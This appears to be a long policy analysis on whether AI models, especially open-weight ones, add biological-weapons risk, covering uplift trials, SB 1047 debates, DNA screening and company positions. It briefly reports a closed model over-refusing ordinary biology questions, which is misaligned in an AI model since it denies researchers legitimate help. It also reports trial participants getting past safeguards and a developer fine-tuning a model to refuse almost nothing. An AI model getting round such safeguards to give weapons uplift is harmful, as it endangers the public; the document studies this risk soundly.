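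Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, then ran a larger study with 57 novices. The novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

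The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them may overstate how well the novices did. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold gap between people with models and people with search engines. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people more skilled with AI would probably have gained more. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

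This is very nearly the comparison that Zuckerberg proposed, and it shows that 2025 models add a great deal on written and computer-based tasks. The experts who advised California in June 2025 had already found growing evidence of weapons risk from novices. The passage quoted in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* relied partly on reports by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their own models. A sceptic could reasonably have discounted that evidence in 2025 because those companies mainly sell closed models. Discounting it is harder after the trial by Zhang and colleagues, who do not work for those companies.

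Zuckerberg's question is still a good one, but people who repeat the old answer in late 2026 are relying on evidence that newer trials have superseded. They could still argue that results from on-screen problems are a poor guide to what a terrorist could do. Turner (2026), who has spent some 15 years in and around biodefence, describes in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* how far the available tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. A fourfold gain in accuracy does not mean that four times as many people could make a weapon.

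### The obstacle is laboratory skill

LeCun made the best-known version of this argument to Fridman in March 2024. He said that building the weapon is much harder than having a list of instructions, and that a language model will not help with the building. He compared it to building a rocket engine, where even experienced engineers with precise instructions will blow up a dozen engines before one works.

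His argument has a respectable basis. Scholars of weapons programmes have long written about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. NTIA made a weaker version of this point, writing that information may not be the highest barrier.

The need for tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, could limit what AI adds even if models can supply everything in the textbooks. But LeCun's conclusion also requires that a model cannot help people acquire that skill and that the people to worry about don't already have it. A model that can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment does part of a supervisor's job. And a trained scientist with bad intentions may already have the skill and lack only the written knowledge.

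When LeCun spoke, nobody had published a trial of whether models help people in a laboratory. He was right to doubt that good answers would easily turn into good laboratory work, but he said flatly that a model would not help when that was still an open question.

The first laboratory trials were too small to establish whether AI adds biological risk. In 2025, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a trial of eight people, and a pilot study of ten people found a trend in favour of the group with AI.

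*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants could spend up to 156 hours in a well-equipped laboratory, working without human guidance on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their main question and method in advance, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

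Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference, which suggests that the Virology Capabilities Test was not proof that novices could now do an expert's job.

The trial had only nine successes in total, though, so it could not rule out a large effect. Its confidence interval runs from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it more than two and a half times. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

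A 1.4-fold gain would not be trivial. If 10 in 1,000 would-be attackers could do the laboratory work without AI, 14 could do it with AI. How much this increase matters depends mostly on how many people try and how much harm each success would do.

The results from the group without AI also count against LeCun's argument, because a lack of laboratory skill stopped most of these beginners but not all of them. About one in fifteen completed the core tasks within eight weeks with only the internet to help them. A lone attacker would probably do worse, since the participants had a good laboratory and half of them were studying biology-related subjects.

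### Why the models did not help more

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice from the models had caused many participants to fail before their laboratory skills could matter.

In one task that began with planning on a computer, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having made the right choices at the planning stage, which gave a success rate of 21% and looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

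The 41% figure may be too high for everyone else, since people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so laboratory skill mattered a good deal. But the models' mistakes account for part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of them. They think a new trial might find more uplift. Nobody can be sure until someone runs one, since the beginners also had trouble asking good questions and rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

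Others at SecureBio argue that the laboratory barrier was never as high as people think. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say that a beginner can learn routine techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. They contend that the simplest routes to harm require only the routine skills. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that 7,500 students enter an annual competition to engineer living organisms.

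The distinction is useful, and LeCun's rocket engine comparison blurs it. But Jia and colleagues are probably too optimistic about how quickly beginners can put the routine skills together. In Hong and colleagues' study, nine of 153 people finished within the eight weeks allowed. Most of the students in Jia and colleagues' examples had teachers, and an attacker might not. The main disagreement is over whether the simplest routes need only basic skills, which researchers cannot safely settle in public.

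The claim that AI adds little risk is harder to defend for people who already have training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also says that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The same month, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon, but they do show that some of the people asking such questions already have laboratory experience. Trials with beginners reveal little about how much a model helps people with that experience.

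The sceptics' best argument is that laboratory skill still stops most beginners, which is well supported at the end of 2026. LeCun's claim that a model will not help with that skill was too strong when he made it and looks weaker now. Some scientists without an obvious stake remain unworried. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists still think existing safeguards are enough.

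### What the trials imply for open models

Nearly all the models that researchers named in these trials were closed. The objection that open models are too weak for the results to matter was fair in 2024 but no longer holds, because the best open models now trail the best closed ones by months, and the trials of 2025 used models that are well over a year old. In OpenAI's own tests in August 2025, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of the models Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave their novices, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. A person running an open model also doesn't have to use the filters that Hong and colleagues had to arrange to switch off.

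Some open-weight developers accept that the risk is real. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that openness carries "distinct, irreversible risks", including biological threats. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, and the preliminary report of a United Nations scientific panel as urging developers and governments to deal with such risks while preserving the benefits of openness. They also cite the international report's assessment that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk, which would allow a developer to admit the risk and still publish.

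The developers of the strongest closed models have found it increasingly hard to show that their models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached its next danger threshold. This was not a finding that the model would provide such help, and a state programme has far more skill and money than a novice. But an open model of similar ability was likely to follow within months, and its developer would have the same difficulty showing it was safe and could not withdraw it after release.

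Developers now compare their models with a search engine less often in their own tests. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial, with no laboratory work, that compared the model with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Such a trial can show whether a new model is more dangerous than one people can already download, but not whether either model is more useful to an attacker than Google, which is the question Zuckerberg asked in 2024.

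## Claims that accept the risk but reject rules on models

A person can believe that AI will help someone build a biological weapon and still think governments shouldn't regulate the models. The newer uplift trials don't refute this position, because it depends on other questions, such as what deters terrorists, who sells the materials and what Chinese companies will publish. People who hold this position aren't downplaying the risk, as long as they really do accept it.

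Some opponents of SB 1047 both objected to rules on models and denied the risk. NetChoice (2024), a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, joined others in asking Governor Newsom to veto the bill. They objected that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and someone very worried about biological risk could agree. But they also called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. That research concerns AI acting alone, not people misusing it. The objection to regulating development could still be right, and it needs a separate answer.

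### Existing law is enough

In August 2024, a16z told Senator Wiener that SB 1047 was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The firm wanted governments to penalise bad conduct rather than target a technology, and it said the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil".

That phrase is part of a constitutional argument. American courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade with other states clearly outweighs its local benefits, so the firm had a legal reason to describe the benefits as tiny. The firm did not say that AI adds nothing to biological risk. If the risk is real, the bill would have no benefits only if it would not have worked or if the threat of prison already deters nearly everyone the bill would have stopped. The firm offered no evidence about deterrence.

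Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, made the case at greater length in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how companies make hammers. He says governments should enforce the laws they have and train prosecutors to handle cases involving AI. His examples are mostly fraud, civil-rights violations and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The argument works fairly well for these crimes. Most fraudsters want to stay free and enjoy the money, courts can order them to repay some of it, and the police learn from early cases how to catch later ones.

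A person who wants to kill thousands of people is much harder to deter. Some attackers expect to die, and others expect that nobody will identify them. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 allows up to life in prison, so someone who already faces a life sentence for killing five people faces little extra punishment for trying to kill five million.

President George H. W. Bush signed the law in 1990, 11 years before letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons*, recalls that the sender was a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial.

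One failure doesn't show how many other attacks the law prevented. Biological agents account for only 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, and fear of prison might be part of the reason. But terrorists who use guns and bombs also face very long sentences, and thousands have attacked anyway. Difficulty and lack of interest are more likely reasons that biological attacks are rare, and AI could reduce the difficulty.

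Existing law can also work before an attack. After 2001, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who possess dangerous agents, even without proof that they meant to build a weapon, so the police can arrest someone who is still preparing. But they have to find that person first, which is harder if the person runs an open model at home.

Pathogens are a closer precedent for AI models than hammers are, and governments already do more than punish the misuse of pathogens. American laboratories must register before they can hold the most dangerous ones, even though misusing them is a crime.

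The firm's letter also weakens the claim that SB 1047 duplicated existing law. While objecting to new liability, a16z wrote that developers' liability under existing law is limited. By its own account, existing law applies to the attacker but hardly to the company that decides whether to publish a model. SB 1047 was mostly about that decision, so its duties were new, though a legislator could still think they were not worth the burden.

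By December 2025 the firm had shifted its position somewhat. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also suggests that a federal office test models' ability to help with biological and other weapons. Such an office would be of little use if criminal law were enough. The simpler argument is still popular, though. In Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, a conversation a16z published in July, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky says existing laws may already address many of the risks attributed to AI.

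### Regulate users, not models

In June 2024 Midha asked for "zero liability at the model layer". He wanted governments to pursue malicious users and invest in defensive AI. He compared holding developers responsible for modified models to holding car makers responsible whenever a driver alters a car and crashes it.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, made a more careful version of this argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He argued that safety is a property of applications, not technologies. In his example, nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its electric motor, and motors have far more good uses than bad ones. On this view, legislatures should regulate applications such as blenders and bombs, but not motors.

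The argument for regulating uses rather than models depends on the government being able to regulate someone between the model and the harm. It often can, as with a hospital that uses AI to read scans and can test the whole system, or a bank that uses it to assess loans and must obey lending laws. But a would-be attacker who downloads a model doesn't need a company to build an application, so regulating use then means catching the attacker, which leads back to the argument about criminal law.

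A rule that covered only how models are used would also burden developers unevenly. People use a closed model through a service that its developer runs, so a legislature could require that developer to watch for dangerous customers. An open-weight developer that only publishes model weights would have no duties under the rule.

Ng conceded that nobody knows how to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards with further training. He offered this as a reason not to hold the developer responsible. It is at least as good a reason to test the model carefully before publishing it, because the developer cannot control it afterwards.

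American courts can hold car makers liable for a defective design, including one that makes injuries worse in a crash somebody else caused. The essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* proposes that liability should usually go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Some people will certainly misuse a widely available product, and often only the designer can do much about it.

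Liability should appeal to people who distrust detailed regulation. LawAI, a research institute, points out that legislators have to know which precautions work before writing precise rules for a new technology. Liability grows with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which usually know more than legislators. Midha rejected both liability and detailed regulation.

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, applying negligence law to the development and release of AI models. Under negligence law, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A developer would fail this test if it skipped a $10 million safeguard against $100 million of expected harm, but not if the safeguard cost $200 million.

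There is a good economic case for limiting open-weight developers' liability. A developer that had to pay for all the harm from its model but received few of the benefits might withhold a model that would do far more good than damage. A negligence rule largely solves this problem, because a careful developer owes nothing even if someone misuses its model. The developer would still face the cost of defending lawsuits and the risk that a jury will judge it harshly after a catastrophe. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* adds that audits, impact assessments and compelled disclosures are harder for start-ups to afford than for large companies. These problems justify writing the standard clearly and exempting small models, but they don't justify zero liability for a developer that ignored its own test results.

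Midha's position would be much stronger if someone other than the developer could stop a biological attack cheaply and reliably. The best candidates are the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

### Control the physical steps

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two House Democrats from Silicon Valley, argued to the speaker of the California Assembly on August 19, 2024, that a model can give advice but an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment. They wrote that the country should deal with AI-assisted weapons through federal rules on the "physical tools" needed to make them, and that "robust controls" already existed for many of the physical threats.

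Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had been more sceptical in her first letter to Wiener, on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. She allowed that the risks of open models might justify strict precautions, "but current evidence suggests otherwise", and cited NTIA's report from the week before. She somewhat overstated NTIA's finding, which was that there was too little evidence to settle the matter either way. On August 15 she and seven colleagues complained to Newsom that the bill was skewed towards "extreme misuse scenarios", as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported.

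The bill's supporters never directly answered the argument about physical tools. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent on August 11, said the bill addressed tangible dangers such as new pathogens and asked developers only to test for them and take reasonable steps. He was replying to Lofgren's first letter, which hadn't mentioned physical tools. After the letter to Newsom, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* that they could override California at any time by passing a federal law, and that they had not passed one.

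Gandhi had found a real weakness in Lofgren and Eshoo's argument, which compared a state bill close to passing with federal rules that mostly did not exist. Controls on dangerous pathogens in laboratories were fairly strong, but controls on synthetic DNA were not. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that the federal screening policy applies to institutions through their research funding, and a report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that screening is not mandatory across the whole private market. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still warning the White House that some sellers might not check their customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders.

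The argument for physical controls is good. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint in biological threats, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it and few companies can make the complex kinds. A seller can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial sellers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided that attackers can't tell which ones do. Attackers who can tell will buy from sellers that don't screen, which is the main reason to make screening compulsory.

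Screening may also get harder as AI improves. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the think tank CSIS, warns that checks based on lists of known sequences will probably miss some AI-designed agents over time. CSIS recommends using AI to judge what an unfamiliar sequence might do.

Good screening would make rules on models less valuable but not worthless. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people attempt an attack, screening stops 80% of them, and safeguards on models would stop half of any who remain. The safeguards would prevent 50 attacks without screening, and 10 of the remaining 20 with it. Whether preventing those 10 justifies the rule depends on the rule's drawbacks and how bad each attack would be. Safeguards on open models might stop far fewer than half, since users can remove them.

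### Who signed the screening letter

On June 4, 2026, a large group of researchers, executives and former officials asked Congress to make DNA synthesis screening and record-keeping compulsory. IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It says there is a real possibility that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors, and that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

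Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a Senate bill to require screening in February, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Dean Ball, a signatory who had worked in government on the administration's revision of the existing policy, said the revision was nine months late, in a comment that a blogger reposted with *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

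Compulsory screening would benefit an open-weight developer at almost no cost to the developer. It would reduce the chance of an attack that might lead to a ban on open models, and it would strengthen the case against regulating models. The DNA companies would pay for the screening, but several of them, including Twist Bioscience, still signed. They have a commercial reason to support it, because many of the largest sellers already screen voluntarily and a law would impose the same expense on competitors that don't.

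Meta was the most prominent company known for open weights to be represented, through the signature of its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Aviya Skowron, head of policy at the non-profit open-model laboratory EleutherAI, and Nathan Lambert of Interconnects also signed. The investors who signed included Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, and Ankit Gupta, one of its partners. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division signed as well.

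FAI lists nobody from a16z, Nvidia, Mistral, Hugging Face or Reflection AI. That is weak evidence of indifference, because the organisers may not have asked them, and a chip company may not see DNA policy as relevant to it. The absence of a16z is the most surprising, because the firm had told legislators for two years to target dangerous acts instead of models, and this was a popular proposal to do that. Its nine-part roadmap for Congress doesn't mention DNA screening either. Anyone who wants governments to control something other than models is more convincing after helping to get that control passed.

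### Openness helps defenders

The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter argued that wide access to strong models makes everyone safer, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and more people can find and fix weaknesses. a16z had made a similar but stronger claim in its 2025 roadmap, writing in a passage mainly about cyberattacks that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it improves the capabilities of both attackers and defenders.

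AI could help both attackers and defenders and still increase the number of successful attacks. If it doubled attempted attacks from 100 to 200 and raised the share that defenders stop from 50% to 60%, successful attacks would rise from 50 to 80. The outcome depends on which side gains more and how quickly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the July letter within days in a statement for the company. He agreed that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders, citing biology. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The signatories had argued only about software, so Amodei was mainly raising a risk they had left out.

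The speed of an outbreak explains much of his worry. Suppose 100 people are infected when doctors first notice a new disease, and that cases double every week. After 14 weeks, or about 100 days, there would be

100 × 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 million cases,

and after 20 weeks about 105 million. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but the sum shows why six weeks matter so much. In 2020 scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing it took most of the year, and manufacturing and distributing enough for the world took much longer. A better AI model could shorten the design stage, which was already short. It would help less with clinical trials, factories and persuading people to be vaccinated.

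Amodei's comparison is too narrow because vaccines are only part of biological defence. Masks, cleaner indoor air and routine wastewater testing work against many pathogens, and a country can have them ready before an outbreak starts. Heavy government investment in these measures would shrink the attacker's advantage, but it had not happened by 2026, and the Belfer Center calls American outbreak detection too reactive.

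Defenders also have a reasonable complaint about closed models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes how readily Anthropic's Claude Fable refuses questions about biology. A vaccine researcher who keeps getting refusals might do better with an open model. But closed developers could check researchers' identities and give them fuller access, which would help defenders without giving everyone else the same access. The case for publishing weights is strongest for the people this scheme would miss, such as scientists at small institutions in poor countries.

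Amodei wants governments to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for biological and other dangers before release. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models and allows that new training methods might make them safer. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Alexander similarly points out that Amodei praises open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers could not publish models that failed, compulsory testing could become a ban on the strongest open models. An open-weight developer therefore has good reason to ask what failing would mean before supporting compulsory tests.

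### China will publish anyway

Opponents of American rules often say the rules would achieve nothing, because Chinese companies would publish equally dangerous models that anyone could download. Lofgren and Eshoo argued similarly about California, writing that a developer could publish a model in another state and Californians would get it over the internet. Wiener had already explained that SB 1047 would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That answers the objection for Meta, but the bill would do little about a Chinese company that doesn't need to sell anything in California.

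The argument has become stronger since 2024. In August of that year, when a16z warned that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up, Meta had just released what was probably the world's strongest open model, so an American rule could have limited how capable a model anyone could download. By December 2026 the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Blocking Ergo would have denied an attacker very little, unless it was unusually good at biology.

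To support their version, Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. These figures matter for American influence and sales but have little bearing on biological risk, since an attacker needs only one copy of one capable model.

If an American developer were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, blocking the release would delay the risk. Suppose the release would add one percentage point to the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and a Chinese company would publish an equally capable model three months later. Blocking the American release would avoid a quarter of a percentage point of risk, or 25,000 expected deaths. These figures are invented, but they show that even a short delay can be valuable if the danger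 is large. A government could also use the three months to tighten DNA screening. If the danger is small, or if Chinese models are already ahead, the delay has little or no value.

China's progress also depends partly on American policy. Anthropic wants tighter controls on sales of advanced chips and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Amodei says such training can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier. Both measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, though not on weights already public. He describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check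 every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide. No government could get Kimi K3.1 Pro switched off this way, because its weights are already public.

Amodei himself accepts the futility argument for one policy. He says banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also admits that his own testing proposal would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to agree to it.

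Agreement with China may be possible. A pandemic would kill Chinese people too, and China belongs to the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Chinese developer Z.ai has written publicly about the irreversible risks of open models. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation on AI and biological weapons may be possible, because it would be in China's interest.

An agreement between the United States and China not to publish dangerous models would be easier to verify than most arms control. A company cannot secretly publish a model for anyone to download, so each country would know almost at once if a developer in the other had broken the agreement. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The two countries would find it much harder to agree on which models were too dangerous and to trust each other's tests. China would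 also have to give up some of the influence it has gained from its open models. An agreement therefore looks possible but not likely soon, and American legislators shouldn't count on one or rule it out.

### Waiting for a first attack

Alexander, who worries a lot about AI and does not sell AI models, accepts that open models could help terrorists but opposes trying to ban them now. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that supporters of open weights are too strong to defeat in advance, and that governments react quickly once a disaster has begun. He writes that AI will make biological terrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Most such attacks kill nobody, so the first AI-assisted one would probably be small, and governments would then act.

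Alexander acknowledges the main weakness of his argument, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. If attempts came at random about once every two years, and AI took one year to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous, there would be about a 61% chance of no attempt in that year. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent and more deadly. If they doubled to one a year, the chance of no warning would still be about 37%.

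A warning would also come too late for some measures to work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s point that early measures might prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible". For example, after a first attack involving an open-weight model, a government could forbid new releases and order hosting companies to remove that model, but the copies that the attacker and others had already downloaded would still work.

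## How well commercial interest predicts what companies say and do

When critics say a company takes a position for profit, they are making a claim about cause and effect, and it can be wrong. A fair way to test it is to predict the company's position from its sources of revenue before looking at what it has said. A critic who starts with the company's statements will nearly always find a motive, because large companies have interests on several sides of most questions.

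Axios applied this idea to the July 2026 open letter, writing that how a company makes money "can help predict its position on open-weight AI". Companies that sell closed models would be expected to be wary of open ones, which could turn AI into a cheap commodity, while companies that sell chips would be expected to want as many models as possible.

The table applies this test to ten companies. The newest is Reflection AI, an American start-up backed by Nvidia. Its chief executive has said that the only way to own intelligence is "if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). The company already had deals with several US government agencies when it unveiled Beam, its first open model, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026).

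| Company | Main revenue | Position the revenue predicts | Actual position | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Favour open models, oppose duties on developers, say little about biology | Opposed SB 1047 and signed the July 2026 letter, but lists biological weapons among its catastrophic risks and keeps its best model closed | Partial |
| Nvidia | Chips | Oppose limits on widely used models | Led the July 2026 letter | Match |
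| Mistral | Hosted and customised models | Oppose duties on open-weight developers | Signed the letter, but also the EU code that asks for assessments of biological risk | Partial |
| Hugging Face | Services around open models | Oppose duties on open-weight developers | Objected to much of SB 1047 | Match |
| Reflection AI | Early contracts, some with US agencies | Rate the risk its own model adds as low | Rated it "Limited", and published detailed tests | Match |
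| OpenAI | Closed models | Favour limits on open rivals | Signed the letter and published gpt-oss | Mismatch |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Unclear | Signed the letter and publishes some open models | No test |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Warn about open models | Did not sign, and replied with a warning about biology | Match |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Fees and profits from stakes in start-ups | Oppose rules on model development | Campaigned against SB 1047 | Match |
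| Z.ai | Coding subscriptions | Say little about biological risk | Co-wrote a framework calling the risks of openness irreversible, but published a model with weak biological safeguards | Partial |

Five clear matches out of ten is limited support for the revenue rule, because a simpler rule does about as well. For the July 2026 letter, the revenue rule predicts that sellers of closed models will refuse to sign and everyone else will sign. Among Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that is right for five of the seven, while guessing that every technology company will sign is right for six. Seven companies are too few to show which rule is better, but the letter is clearly poor evidence that revenue drives positions.

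Revenue also seems to be a better predictor of which rules a company opposes than of whether it will deny the danger. Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai have acknowledged in writing that open models could add to biological risk. The strongest denial among these companies came from Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with no model of its own to test.

### Same revenue, different positions

OpenAI and Anthropic make money in much the same way, and in July 2026 both were preparing to go public. Axios noted that cheap open models could reduce both companies' profit margins. OpenAI signed the letter anyway and Anthropic did not, so selling closed models cannot by itself explain either choice.

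OpenAI had plausible commercial reasons to sign. It publishes some open models, and signing did not require it to give anything up. Google is in a similar position and also rents computers to people who run open models. But a critic who would have treated a refusal as proof of self-interest cannot treat the signature as proof too, because neither outcome is evidence for a theory that fits both.

Anthropic's position does match its revenue, but, as with accelerationists who start AI companies, the belief may have come before the financial interest.

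### Sceptics with little money at stake

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, do not depend on venture returns or sales of leading models. In August 2024 they joined Hugging Face in objecting to SB 1047. In their letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in full, the signatories supported the bill's goals and welcomed its plan for public computing resources. They wanted legislators to define "reasonable assurance" more clearly and to divide responsibility between model developers and deployers.

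These objections overlap heavily with those from companies that had much more to lose, which shows that people can raise them without a large financial stake. But Mozilla and EleutherAI had their own interest in the outcome, because both exist partly to promote open technology and a rule that discouraged it would have set back their work. An outsider also cannot tell how much of the joint letter came from Hugging Face, which did have a commercial interest.

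The letter's signatories also downplayed the risk slightly in a passage about updating the bill's computing threshold. They said regulators should respond quickly as AI "proves not to cause 'critical harms'", but not what regulators should do if AI proved to cause them. Mozilla's introduction called the harms "as of now theoretical", which was fair in 2024, but the signatories assumed that later evidence would show AI does not cause them.

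Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are probably the best-known academic sceptics. They helped set out the marginal-risk approach to open models in 2024, and they have argued that defences against misuse mostly belong outside the model. Their reputation as critics of exaggerated claims about AI could make it hard for them to change their views, but neither depends on selling open models.

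In 2024, they and their colleagues also took a milder view than some investors did. They found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added, while Midha called the concerns behind SB 1047 "non-existent". Commercial interest might explain why Midha went further, though it isn't needed to explain the milder view. This is only one comparison, and temperament could also explain the difference.

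### What developers found when they tested their own models

Testing a model for biological risk costs money and can produce a result the developer doesn't want, so it is usually better evidence of how seriously a company takes the risk than signing a letter is.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran an unusually demanding test in which its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. The resulting study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, and trained it further on biology and on using a web browser.

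The retrained model improved substantially. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

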